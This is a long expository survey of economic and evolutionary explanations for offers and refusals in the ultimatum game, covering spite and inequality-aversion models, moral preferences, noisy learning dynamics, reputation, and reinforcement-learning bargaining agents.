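Rotemberg replaces the constant spite with anger that an offer can trigger. Each person is mildly altruistic and expects others to have at least some minimum of altruism too. The responder does not get angry as long as the proposer might meet that minimum. Once an offer shows that the proposer falls short of it, the responder becomes angry and is willing to pay up to a dollar to destroy a dollar of the proposer's. In his main example, the most demanding responders require only that the proposer value their dollar at 20 cents. That is enough for some proposers to offer half, because a lower offer would reveal that they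 fall short.

With risk-neutral proposers, responders in the model accept an offer of zero more than half the time, while a compilation by Glenn Harrison and Kevin McCabe puts the real figure at about a third. Rotemberg closes the gap with the taste for gambling mentioned earlier. Giving by dictators needs a separate explanation, since people who value another's dollar at less than their own won't give money away without some other reason. Rotemberg's dictators give because they fear discovery.

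His explanation of proposers' behaviour is therefore much closer to the expectation account. Proposers care a little about the other player, but they make large offers mainly because they expect small ones to cause trouble. Fairness still matters mostly because unfair offers anger the responder.

### Doing the right thing

People may offer half because they think it is right, regardless of how they feel about inequality. In a preliminary survey for *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, 92 percent of 177 people said that half was the morally right offer, and 72 percent of 176 said that half was also the right minimum to accept.

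The main study tried to separate a desire to do the right thing from a dislike of inequality. People chose between 13 cents for each of three players and a split of 15, 23 and 13 cents. The experimenter called the equal option "nice" for some participants and the unequal one "nice" for others. Someone who picks whichever option has the label presumably wants to do the right thing, and the study tested whether such people play the ultimatum game differently. It reports no causal effect of moral preferences on offers or refusals. A dislike of inequality fitted the behaviour better, with some self-interest behind the offers. This result counts against one kind of moral motive, a readiness to follow a label, but other kinds may work differently.

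Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe study one of these, which economists call universalisation. Their players put weight κ on what they would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ on what they actually earn. Roles are assigned at random, so a strategy consists of both an offer and a minimum acceptable offer. A player who would refuse their own offer would get nothing if matched with a copy of themselves.

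With linear utility, and for a player whose offer is no lower than their own minimum, the minimum becomes

αM / (1 − κ + 2α).

With α = 0.5, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 raises the minimum from 25 to 33 percent of the pie. With α = 0 the minimum stays at zero for any κ below 1. Morality of this sort makes an envious person tougher, but it can't make anyone refuse a positive offer without envy. (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call α spite, since it puts a negative weight on a richer person's money.)

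They then estimated the three parameters from an experiment that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger ran at Tilburg University, using 96 of its 136 participants. A mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates each type's parameters and share. With three types, it gave these results:

| Type | Share | α | β | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Predicted minimum acceptable offer |
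|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much, refuses a little | 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| Gives some, accepts everything | 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| Gives nothing, refuses a little | 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

Two of the types refuse some positive offers, but as dictators one gives generously and the other gives nothing. With logarithmic utility, a dictator gives roughly a share (β + κ)/(1 + κ) of the pie, so the generous type gives partly out of guilt (β) and partly out of universalisation (κ). The third type has a negative β, which means that it enjoys being ahead, and this pleasure cancels both motives.

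If these types are real, a refusal is poor evidence that the responder is fair-minded, since the larger group of refusers would keep everything if they could. But these are predictions from choices in other games, and nobody in the data played as a dictator or named a minimum acceptable offer. The generous type's α also has a standard error of 0.08, so it may well be zero, in which case that type would accept any offer. Better support comes from a 2014 study by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues. They observed both dictator choices and minimums, and found that people who gave either nothing or half as dictators were the most likely to set high minimums.

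### One set of parameters for many games

One objection to all these utilities is that economists fit them after the fact. Fehr and Schmidt chose their population to match ultimatum play. About 40 percent of proposers offered half, so they gave 40 percent of the population a β of 0.6. The model's match with ultimatum offers is therefore no evidence for it, just as beliefs inferred from offers can't explain those offers.

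The reply is that a person's taste for fairness should stay the same from game to game. A selfish player's expectations can differ between games, so an account based on expectations can assume new ones for each game. Fehr and Schmidt have to keep tastes fixed, and they applied the same population of players to other experiments in what they call a rather crude test.

One was the public good game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. With four players, each dollar paid in might return 50 cents to every member, so the group gains but the giver loses. A player with β below 0.5 pays nothing whatever the others do, and one such player is enough to make the rest stop paying. Only 2.6 percent of random groups would have no such player, so nearly everyone should pay nothing. Across 12 sets of results with 1,042 subjects, 73 percent paid nothing in the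 last round.

If players can also pay to punish each other, envious players will punish those who contribute less. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61 percent of groups have the members needed to sustain full contributions, and in an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter about 80 percent of subjects contributed everything. The result fits the predicted direction, but the 61 percent is a looser prediction than it appears, because it assumes that the most envious people also feel the most guilt and it counts groups in which full contributions are just one of many equilibria. The model also correctly predicts that tastes for fairness stop mattering when several proposers compete for one responder.

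The model fits the comparison between ultimatum and dictator games less well. In the model, a proposer offers exactly half only if β is at least 0.5, and the same person would also give half as a dictator. Rotemberg therefore argues that even splits should be equally common in both games. In Forsythe and colleagues' data, about half of the proposers but only a fifth of the dictators split the money evenly. Making guilt nonlinear doesn't explain the difference, because it changes only what the less generous players do.

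The objection is weaker if offers come in coarse steps. If Fehr and Schmidt's population divides $10 in whole dollars, the responders who want four ninths have to get $5, and a proposer with β = 0.25 values an offer of $5 at 5 and one of $4 at 4.95. So 70 percent of proposers would offer half, against 40 percent of dictators. The difference of 30 points is about right, but both percentages are too high and the result depends on a margin of five cents.

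The model fails more plainly on very generous offers. When the Dutch responders considered an offer of the whole pie, only a little over 55 percent accepted. The model rules out such refusals, because turning down 100 out of 100 would require a β of at least 1, and turning down 70 would require one above 1.75.

The parameters that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used predict much smaller amounts than other studies have found. Individual estimates for the 96 participants predict an average gift of 16 percent, while a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel found 28 percent and Brañas-Garza and colleagues found 40 percent. The predicted minimum acceptable offer averages 3 percent of the pie, against 33 percent in the study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Because of these gaps, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the exercise as qualitative. They note that a third of the participants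 had a negative α, that people behave more generously when they don't yet know their role, and that the original games offered only two choices at a time. In those games, 81 percent accepted splits as unequal as 85–15.

The logarithm probably contributes as well, because it makes the first few cents so valuable that even an envious responder hates to lose them. Under linear utility, the α and κ of the two refusing types would give minimum acceptable offers of about 13 and 20 percent instead of 1.4 and 3. Estimates made under one utility don't strictly transfer to another, but the logarithm seems both to produce sensible gifts and to nearly eliminate refusals.

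Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a stricter test, in which researchers estimate each person's α and β in one game and then check whether that person behaves accordingly in another. The 2025 comparison does not meet this standard because the gifts and minimums it uses as a benchmark came from different people.

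## Offers as the product of learning, noise and reputation

Unlike an envious responder, a selfish one has no reason to refuse a low offer. Selfish players who learn by trial and error can still settle on generous offers, because a proposer loses much more from a mistake than a responder does. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give an example with a pie of 10. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 loses 1. A proposer whose offer of 1 is refused loses 8 if the responder would have accepted 2. Proposers therefore learn quickly to avoid offers that fail, while responders learn slowly to accept them. If proposers stop making low offers before responders have learned to accept them, responders have no further chance to learn.

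### Responders with little to learn from

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models this process. In the simplest version, proposers choose between two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and every responder accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, and some responders refuse it. Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. A proposer earns 2 from the high offer and an average of 3y from the low one, so the high offer is better when y is below two thirds. Responders who would accept a low offer earn 1 more than those who would refuse it, but only when they receive one, which happens with probability 1 − x.

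The model uses replicator dynamics, a rule from biology under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

When nearly all proposers make the high offer, 1 − x is close to zero and y hardly changes. If fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low offer at that point, proposers have no reason to try one.

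If some proposers keep making low offers, responders could still learn to accept them. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise, meaning that a small share of each population keeps adopting strategies at random, perhaps by confusing this game with another. Noise among proposers keeps some low offers in the population, while noise among responders pushes y towards one half, where a low offer earns only 1.5 on average. High offers can survive if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, however small both noise levels are. Even then, a population that starts close to the selfish outcome stays there. The result also depends on the payoffs. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5, low offers would earn 2.5 on average when half the responders accept them, and high offers would disappear at any small noise level.

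In the full version, players divide 40 units, each responder has a minimum acceptable offer, and all strategies start out equally common. Almost all proposers end up making the same offer:

| Noise among proposers | Responder noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

An offer of 9 is a little over a fifth of the pie, and a few tough responders are enough to stop proposers from offering less. If the offer is accepted, a proposer keeps 31 by offering 9 and 32 by offering 8, so the lower offer earns no more on average if at least one responder in 32 would refuse it. Random mistakes alone would give only one responder in 40 a minimum of 9. *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025) shows that the others come from responders who demand more than 9 by mistake.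 These responders earn almost nothing and soon switch, some of them to 9.

Gale and colleagues suggest that responders would be noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. They set each population's noise to αβ/(α + gap), where α and β are constants and the gap is the difference between the best and worst expected payoffs open to its members. When proposers offer 9, the gap is about 31 for proposers and 9 for responders. With both constants at 1, noise is about 0.03 among proposers and 0.1 among responders. All 16 combinations of constants that they tried led to an offer of 9.

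Responders' starting minimums matter more. When every responder began with a minimum of 1, proposers ended up offering 1. Starting minimums of 5 led to offers of 5, and starting minimums of 10 or somewhat more usually led to offers of 10. So the model can preserve high minimums but doesn't create them. Gale and colleagues reply that people bring norms to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where proposers have less power, and so probably start with minimums above a fifth of the sum. Their reply resembles the defence of the expectation account that appeals to a wider game.

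They warn against taking the figure of a fifth seriously, since other assumptions about noise give other numbers. A fifth is about half of what people offer in experiments. Responders in the model also refuse almost no offers once it settles, whereas laboratory responders keep refusing.

One explanation for generous offers is that experiments end too early. In a model Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, players become more likely to repeat choices that have paid well. Their simulated offers stay near generous levels for long periods, and Roth and Erev suggest that experiments observe people during this stage. Gale and colleagues find a similar stage in their model. With noise of 0.1 among proposers and 0.001 among responders, offers stay at 7 for a while before falling to 1. Gale and colleagues agree that refusals in late rounds belong to this middle stage, but they trust their model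 less there because its predictions depend on the fine details of how people learn.

Learning helps to explain selfish behaviour in some similar games. In a simplified version of the "best shot" game, the first player can pay for a public good, which gives them 0.4 and the second player 3.7, or leave the second player to decide. If the second player then pays, the payoffs are reversed; otherwise both get nothing. The first player does better by paying only if about nine in ten second players would refuse to pay, and random mistakes push that share only towards half. The model therefore favours the selfish outcome, in which the second player pays, and Vesna Prasnikar and Roth's experiments on the full game produced results consistent with it. In Fehr and Schmidt's invented population, by contrast, 70 percent of second players are envious enough to refuse in the simplified version.

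### Learning rates and population size

Van Schoor's main objection is that Gale and colleagues count the proposers' faster learning twice. In replicator dynamics, a strategy with share s and payoff π in a population with average payoff m grows at the rate

s(π − m) = m · s(π/m − 1).

On the right-hand side, s(π/m − 1) describes people who copy others in proportion to the others' earnings. The factor m sets how often people reconsider their strategy, so a population with higher earnings learns faster. At an offer of 9, proposers earn about 31 and responders about 9, so proposers already reconsider more than three times as often. Gale and colleagues then make responders noisier because they have less at stake, so the same difference enters the model twice.

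The objection limits the result but doesn't refute it. In 1994, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had used a version of the dynamics without the extra factor. When the two populations were equally noisy, offers fell to the selfish level instead of settling at 7. When responders were noisier, the outcome was still 9.

Van Schoor argues that a second objection is more serious. The equations describe infinitely large populations, in which chance events cancel out. In simulations of individual people who copy one another, the results reliably matched the equations only when each population had well over a million members. Smaller populations should end at or near the selfish outcome. To explain how bargaining norms developed in human communities, the model would need communities far larger than those in which people can plausibly observe and copy each other.

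### Where the mutants come from

David Rand and colleagues published another evolutionary model in 2013. It has 100 players, each with an offer and a minimum acceptable offer between 0 and 1, and everyone plays everyone else in both roles. One player at a time dies at random. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to supply the replacement, with a probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π is the payoff and w is the strength of selection. Most newcomers inherit their parent's strategy, but some are mutants, with a new offer and minimum drawn at random from the whole range.

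Akdeniz and van Veelen object to this last step. A mutant's offer and minimum are 0.5 on average, whatever its parent did. Once selection has brought a population down to offers of 0.1, most mutants are more generous and more demanding than the players around them. Mutation therefore pushes up the population's average offer and average minimum, even without any difference in how much mistakes lower payoffs. Akdeniz and van Veelen call these mutations global and replace them with local ones, which change a trait by at most 0.1 from the parent's value. This removes nearly all of the bias, except for trait values close to 0 and 1.

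Average offers and minimums then fall considerably. The difference in losses from mistakes still has a visible effect, because proposers now keep their offers some way above the average minimum as a safety margin. But selection must be much weaker than before to produce the averages found in laboratories. At moderate or strong selection, even a mutation rate of 1 isn't always enough to produce them.

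Weakening selection can produce any average offer between 0 and 0.5, whether mutations are global or local. Without selection, traits drift over the whole allowed range, so their long-run average is the midpoint of that range. If the model had allowed offers only up to 0.6, the average would have approached 0.3 instead. Matching the laboratory average is therefore weak evidence about why people make generous offers.

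Other predictions get worse as selection weakens. When mutations are also rare, members of a population are nearly identical at any given time, but the population drifts almost anywhere. Laboratory groups vary much more within each group and much less between groups. The simulated offers and minimums also move almost independently, so the average minimum is above the average offer nearly half the time. However, Joseph Henrich and colleagues' comparisons of many societies show that real offers are related to the offer that would earn the most in the same society.

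Akdeniz and van Veelen made the same change to the model of Gale and colleagues, and again needed much higher mutation rates to reach the same offers. They conclude that both results were mainly due to biased mutation. They also found that, at low mutation rates, the original model can settle at any of several offers under the same settings. Gale and colleagues seem to have missed this.

Van Schoor offers a partial defence of the older model, which usually settles on an offer of 7 out of 40 when noise is 0.1 in both populations. He changed the mistakes so that about half of them landed on 20, the equal split. The offer rose to 9 when he changed only the proposers' mistakes, stayed at 7 when he changed both populations', and fell to 6 when he changed only the responders'. It should have risen in that last case if high mutants simply pulled behaviour upwards. It fell because responders who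 demand 20 earn so little that they soon switch, and fewer mistakes land on the low minimums that determine whether an offer of 7 can survive. Biased mistakes therefore affect offers in this model less directly than Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest, though this doesn't rescue the model of Rand and colleagues.

### Mistakes by selfish players

A non-evolutionary approach assumes that people are selfish but imprecise. It uses quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players are more likely to choose options with higher expected payoffs, and their expectations account for other players' mistakes. They choose at random when the precision parameter λ is 0, and the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. Quantal response equilibrium can be combined with any preferences, and Akdeniz and van Veelen tested it with selfish ones.

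They use two versions. In the first, a responder reacts to each offer separately and accepts a share x of the pie with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λx)).

Responders accept an offer of nothing half the time, since they have nothing to gain or lose, and they accept every positive offer more often than not. With λ = 8, they accept a 10 percent offer 69 percent of the time and a 20 percent offer 83 percent of the time. A selfish proposer who knows this does best to offer about 21 percent. Noise can therefore make a moderately generous offer profitable, but the best offer stays below 22 percent for every value of λ.

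Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this version on 1,496 pooled responses to actual offers. Their fitted acceptance curve has the same form, with −1.035 + 7.463x in place of λx. It puts acceptance of a zero offer at 26 percent. Responders refuse offers below about 14 percent more often than they accept them, whereas imprecise selfish responders would never do so.

In the second version, responders choose a minimum acceptable offer in advance. A lower minimum never earns a selfish responder less than a higher one, and it earns more whenever some proposers make offers between the two minimums. So zero should be the most common minimum, and higher minimums should become steadily rarer. But in data on roughly 2,500 people from eight studies, more people had minimums between a quarter and half of the pie than below a quarter. Asking for minimums in advance tends to raise refusals, but that can't explain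 the failure of the first version, which Akdeniz and van Veelen tested on replies to actual offers.

The evolutionary models share this problem. In both, refusing an offer can only reduce a player's payoff, and mutation keeps bringing back the strategies that selection removes. Lower minimums should therefore be more common than higher ones, whether mutations are global or local. Raising the mutation rate can bring the average minimum up to the level seen in the laboratory, but it doesn't produce a peak between a quarter and half.

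Minimums could form a peak at half if mistakes are not random and confused responders fall back on a rule such as "refuse anything less than half". But when Gale and colleagues put up to 95 percent of mistakes on the equal split, few responders stayed at that minimum, because it earned so little. They could also say that laboratory minimums come from norms that people haven't yet unlearned. Norms would then explain the refusals, and noise would explain only why they last, which leaves the existence of the norms unexplained.

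Experience doesn't seem to stop responders from refusing low offers either. Cooper and Dutcher find that responders refuse very low offers more often in later rounds, which is hard to reconcile with any model in which refusing only loses money.

### What selfish proposers should do

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that people deviate from selfishness. However, their tests against the pooled data use only responders' behaviour. The tests show that refusals are not just mistakes by people who only want money, but do not show that proposers care about anyone else's payoff.

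A selfish, risk-neutral proposer who expects responders to follow the fitted acceptance curve earns the most by offering about a third of the pie. That offer earns the proposer 54 percent of the pie on average, compared with 47 percent for an equal split and 39 percent for an offer of 10 percent. The same data that rule out noise as the source of refusals therefore show that selfish proposers have a good reason to be generous. Average offers are higher still, at around 40 percent, so caution, mistaken beliefs or a taste for fairness may also play a part.

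### Refusals that earn money later

Refusing can also be profitable if future proposers hear about it. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) shows this first with two possible offers, for example 40 and 10 out of 100. Tough players offer 40 and refuse 10. Lenient players also offer 40 but accept 10. Greedy players offer 10 and accept either amount.

Without information about past behaviour, greedy players take over. As long as everyone offers 40, tough and lenient players earn the same, so their numbers drift at random. Once enough players are lenient, offering 10 becomes profitable and greedy players spread.

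Now suppose that people who normally offer 40 sometimes learn that a responder has accepted less, and so offer lenient and greedy responders 37 on average. Tough responders still get 40, so they now earn more than lenient ones, and would do so however small the reduction. In a population of only tough and greedy players, the tough ones spread once they make up more than 37 percent. All-tough and all-greedy populations are both stable, but a larger range of starting points leads to the all-tough one, and Nowak and colleagues argue that random disturbances favour it in the long run. In their full model, offers and minimums can take any value. Both end up near zero when proposers cannot learn what a responder has accepted before, and fair offers evolve when they can.

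The criticism of the noise models doesn't apply to this model because a lower minimum is no longer always better. Accepting a low offer earns money now but can lead to worse offers later. The most common minimum can therefore be well above zero, and high minimums don't depend on constant mistakes.

Akdeniz and van Veelen built their own version with local mutations. A proposer knows the responder's minimum with a fixed probability, and three traits evolve: the offer a player makes when it doesn't know the minimum, the highest known minimum it will match, and its own minimum as a responder. As the probability rises from zero, minimums rise because tough responders get better offers from proposers who know their minimums. Uninformed proposers then raise their offers too, since they are more likely to face a tough responder. As in an expectation account, they care only about their own payoff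 and respond to the refusals they can expect. If proposers always know the minimum, the responder in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to call the mechanism commitment, because proposers might recognise tough responders without knowing their history. They cite a 2018 experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people could predict refusals from faces to some extent. Tough responders want to be recognised, while lenient ones would rather not be. The model fixes how much proposers know and leaves out these opposing incentives.

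Responders in an anonymous, one-off experiment have no reputation to protect, so the reputation model can explain their refusals only if people have acquired a lasting habit or preference from other dealings. The model then describes where a dislike of low offers might come from, and it can be true alongside a model that describes the dislike as envy. There is some evidence that reputation matters. Van Schoor cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher and by Anders Poulsen and Jonathan Tan in which responders raised their minimums when later proposers could learn about their behaviour. A habit of this kind should also make people more tolerant of splits chosen by a computer, since refusing those does not build a reputation for toughness. The Dutch responders were more tolerant of such splits, although many still refused them.

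A reputation for toughness is hard to maintain because a responder can show toughness only by refusing a low offer, and if toughness works, proposers stop making low offers. Van Schoor therefore calculates what proposers know from the offers and replies that occur. When proposers learn only about acceptances of low offers, a population that starts with low offers keeps making them, though very little information is enough to sustain high offers once they exist. When proposers learn about refusals and reward them with better offers, high offers can emerge from low ones, but behaviour often cycles and many refusals continue. With both kinds of information, rewards for past refusals can lift a population out of low offers, and the penalty for accepting too little then keeps offers high.

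## What programs trained only on payoff learn to offer

A human proposer who offers half may value fairness or may expect a lower offer to be refused, and the offer alone doesn't show which. With a learned agent, a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules, the designer can leave fairness out of the reward. If the program still offers half, then generous offers don't require a preference for fairness in the proposer, though people may still make them for other reasons. The responder's design matters just as much, because a proposer that seeks only payoff will be generous only if low offers are refused.

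### A value for every offer

Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, built a simple learner of this kind. Unlike the evolutionary models, in which strategies spread through a population, it adjusts its offers from its own results. The proposer keeps a table with a value Q(x) for each possible offer x, and all values start at zero. When it makes the offer x for the nth time and earns r, it updates the value:

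Q(x) ← Q(x) · (n − 1)/n + r/n.

This makes Q(x) the average payoff from x so far. The program then chooses by an "ε-greedy" rule. With probability 1 − ε it makes the offer with the highest Q(x), and with a small probability ε it picks one of the others at random. Without this exploration, it could settle on the first offer that happened to succeed and never find a better one.

Suppose the proposer has offered 40 out of 100 four times and the responder has accepted three times. The payoffs were 60, 60, 60 and 0, so Q(40) is 45. Dividing by the 60 that the proposer keeps gives 0.75, the observed acceptance rate. In general,

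Q(x) = (100 − x) · p̂(x),

where p̂(x) is the share of past offers of x that the responder accepted. This is the selfish proposer's expected payoff, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs. The table therefore contains an acceptance curve, although nothing in the program represents the responder or its motives. An expectation account is true of such a proposer by construction, and the experiments show which offers it leads to with different responders.

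The learned expectation is crude. The program stores a separate value for each offer, so a refusal of 39 doesn't lower the value of 38. A plain average also gives old results as much weight as new ones, which Zhong and colleagues point out makes sense only if the responder never changes. After 3,000 accepted offers of 35, it takes 250 refusals to bring that offer's average payoff down from 65 to 60. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues moved the responder's minimum acceptable offer between 35 and 60 percent at set times. The proposer tracked the changes only when it had enough rounds.

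### Small offers, large offers and the responder's rule

In the first experiment both players learned, the pie was 63 units, and neither player remembered the previous round. The responder kept a value for accepting and a value for refusing each possible offer. In each run the proposer settled on a different offer below 10, which the responder accepted. Refusing always yields nothing, so once the responder has accepted a particular positive offer, accepting that offer has a higher value than refusing it from then on. In the run Zhong and colleagues print, the responder refused opening offers of 19, 6 and 1 and then accepted 37, which the proposer repeated. By round 486 the proposer was offering 3. Larger pies, up to 1,023 units, led to the same outcome after more rounds.

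This result also limits the argument of Gale and colleagues, whose responders learned slowly to accept low offers because they lost little by refusing. An ε-greedy responder picks the option with the higher value whether the difference is 1 unit or 30, so small stakes don't slow it down in the same way. Whether payoff-driven learning favours generous offers therefore depends on how the learning rule treats small differences.

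Zhong and colleagues then replaced the learning responder with one that refused any offer below 40 out of 100. The proposer learned to offer 40, which is the best reply to a fixed minimum of 40, though they describe it as the emergence of cooperation.

The most instructive responder rotated its minimum through 40, 50 and 60. The proposer had no memory with which to follow the rotation, so all it could learn was how each offer did on average:

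| Offer | Rounds in which it succeeds | Payoff when it succeeds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 3 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 in 3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 60 | all | 40 | 40 |

The proposer learned to offer 60, which is the selfish best reply even though it gives away more than half. A taste for equality could not explain this offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a proposer who gives 60 has less money than with an equal split and also feels envy at being behind. A proposer that could follow the rotation would offer 40, 50 and 60 in turn and earn 50 on average, 10 units a round more than this one, which does not know the next minimum. Zhong and colleagues note that following the rotation would require remembering at least one previous move.

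A proposer can sometimes earn more by offering less than the responder's highest minimum. If the responder's minimum rotated through 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, offers at those levels would earn the proposer 26.7, 33.3 and 20 on average, so the best offer would be an equal split.

When both learners had memory, the proposer's choice could depend on the responder's last reply, and the responder's choice could depend on the last offer and its own reply to it. Within 2,000 rounds, the proposer settled on offering 55 or 56 out of 100, and the responder's minimum settled at the same level.

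The two selfish programs did not learn to be more than fair entirely from each other, because Zhong and colleagues wrote part of the responder's behaviour by hand. After it accepts an offer, the responder must set its next minimum equal to that offer, and it uses its learned values only after a refusal. If it has just accepted 55, it refuses 54, whatever it has learned about the worth of 54 units. The proposer therefore can't cut an accepted offer without losing the next deal, whereas the proposer in the first experiment could cut freely.

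The rule explains why offers don't drift down, but not why they stop at 55. It would also keep offers from falling below 30 once an offer of 30 had been accepted. Zhong and colleagues don't settle the question, but wonder whether the initial random choices matter. They may well matter. If the first offer and the first minimum are both random between 0 and 100, the offers that succeed average about 67, because larger offers succeed more often. Exploration may also push offers up, since a random higher offer raises the next minimum and makes the proposer's usual offer fail. Neither effect explains why offers stop at 55 in particular. The experiment is good evidence that a selfish proposer will give more than half to a responder that refuses every cut, but it does little to show that a selfish responder learns to refuse cuts.

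In a further experiment, learners met agents with fixed rules. Greedy agents offered 30 and accepted only 70 or more, fair agents offered 50 and accepted 50 or more, and generous agents offered 70 and accepted 30 or more. If the three types are equally common, offers of 30, 50 and 70 earn 23.3, 33.3 and 30 on average, so offering half is again the best choice for a selfish player. Zhong and colleagues let the more successful rules spread. The fair rule took over, and the learners became fair too. They averaged 40.1 points at the end, compared with 43.8 for the fair agents, perhaps because they lost some deals while exploring.

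### A simulated human responder

In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained proposers against a model of how people respond. The simulated responder estimates the difference in utility between an offer and what it expected, and accepts if the difference is positive. A negative mood makes losses weigh more heavily and low offers less acceptable, and a positive mood does the reverse.

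The proposer chooses among eleven offers, from nothing to the whole pie in steps of a tenth. For each offer, it counts acceptances, S, and refusals, F. Before every round, it draws a plausible acceptance rate for each offer from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, multiplies that rate by the value of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest result. This method, Thompson sampling, needs no separate rule for exploration because an offer with few trials has a wide distribution, so the proposer sometimes draws a rate high enough to try it again.

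Here the acceptance curve is explicit. The proposers learned to offer 50 percent to a responder in a neutral mood, 60 percent to one in a negative mood and 40 percent to one in a positive mood. They had the same learning rule and no fairness term each time, so the differences came from what they had learned about the responder. Fairness is still part of the explanation, though, because Nobandegani and colleagues describe the simulated responder as averse to inequality. They also suggest that human proposers may choose offers by mentally simulating a responder, probably with a simpler model and much stronger prior beliefs. That would explain human offers by expectations about the responder, but the simulations don't test it.

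### Learning to hold out

A responder that takes future rewards into account can learn to refuse without a hand-written rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, a choice a in situation s brings a payoff π and leads to a new situation s′. The program then updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [π + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the choices a′ open to it in s′. The learning rate η determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count.

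In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two such programs play each other for 100 million rounds, taking turns as proposer. Each program could offer 30, 50 or 80 percent of the pie and chose the minimum it would accept from the same three levels, basing both choices on the last round's offer and minimum. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the programs kept most of what they had already learned and gave future payoffs heavy weight. Under these settings, most pairs ended up offering and demanding half, and most of the rest settled on 30 percent. The share that chose half depended on how low the lowest option was. Nearly all pairs chose half when the lowest option was 10 percent, and about 80 percent of pairs did when it was 25 percent. When it was 45 percent, the two outcomes were about equally common.

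High offers and high minimums disappear first because they earn little. If the proposer then offers half to a responder that would accept 30, it learns that it can offer less. A responder that receives 30 may try demanding half. If the proposer raises its offer to half, the pair stays there. Otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting 30.

A responder can gain from refusing low offers only if it gives enough weight to future rounds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a player that is always the responder values receiving 0.3 of the pie every round at 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, and receiving 0.5 at 5. If the proposer raises its offer from 0.3 to 0.5 after k refusals, holding out is worth 5 · 0.9ᵏ, which is more than 3 for up to four refusals. With γ = 0.1, the two streams are worth only 0.33 and 0.56, and even one refusal loses more than it can gain. In the simulations, short-sighted players settled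 on the low offer. Players with a high learning rate also failed to sustain fair offers, because new results kept erasing what they had learned.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of accumulated reward is enough to explain fair behaviour. That is true of the game they simulated, in which a refusal can change what the same partner offers next, but an anonymous responder who plays only once gains nothing by refusing. They also compare their results with human refusals and say that responders reject offers below 20 percent about 80 percent of the time. But that number comes from how many simulated players settled on each minimum acceptable offer, and by then almost every simulated deal succeeds, while human responders go on refusing.

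In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe another study by Wu and colleagues in which players on a grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and minimums. Patience and a long memory again made fair outcomes more common. Zheng, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that other models of adaptive or imperfectly rational players might reproduce the same patterns.

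The results also depend on what the proposer can observe. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that about 85 percent of choices were fair in the original payoff-only setting. When they let the proposer see only its own last offer, fair offers disappeared unless the responder had a strong enough fairness reward. The original proposer could see the responder's last minimum acceptable offer, which a human proposer normally can't. The restricted proposer saw less than a human, who at least knows whether the last offer was accepted, so neither version closely matches a laboratory game.

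### Adding fairness to the reward

Programs with a fairness reward provide a useful comparison because their tastes are known too. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, used Fehr and Schmidt's utility as the reward, with α = 0.6 for envy and two different levels of guilt, β. The learner could make any offer from a pie of 100:

| Guilt (β) | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted offer | Average learned offer |
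|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | 50 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | yes | 27.3 | 27.7 |

A proposer with β = 0.3 has the same best offers as one that feels no guilt. The offer of 27.7 therefore reflects the responder's envy and gives almost no information about the proposer's own tastes.

Zhang and colleagues kept the three possible offers of 30, 50 and 80 percent and gave each player two value tables, one for payoff and one for a bonus that both players receive when their payoffs are equal. A weight ω determines how much the second table counts. Raising the weight or the bonus increased the share of fair offers from about 85 percent to nearly 100 percent.

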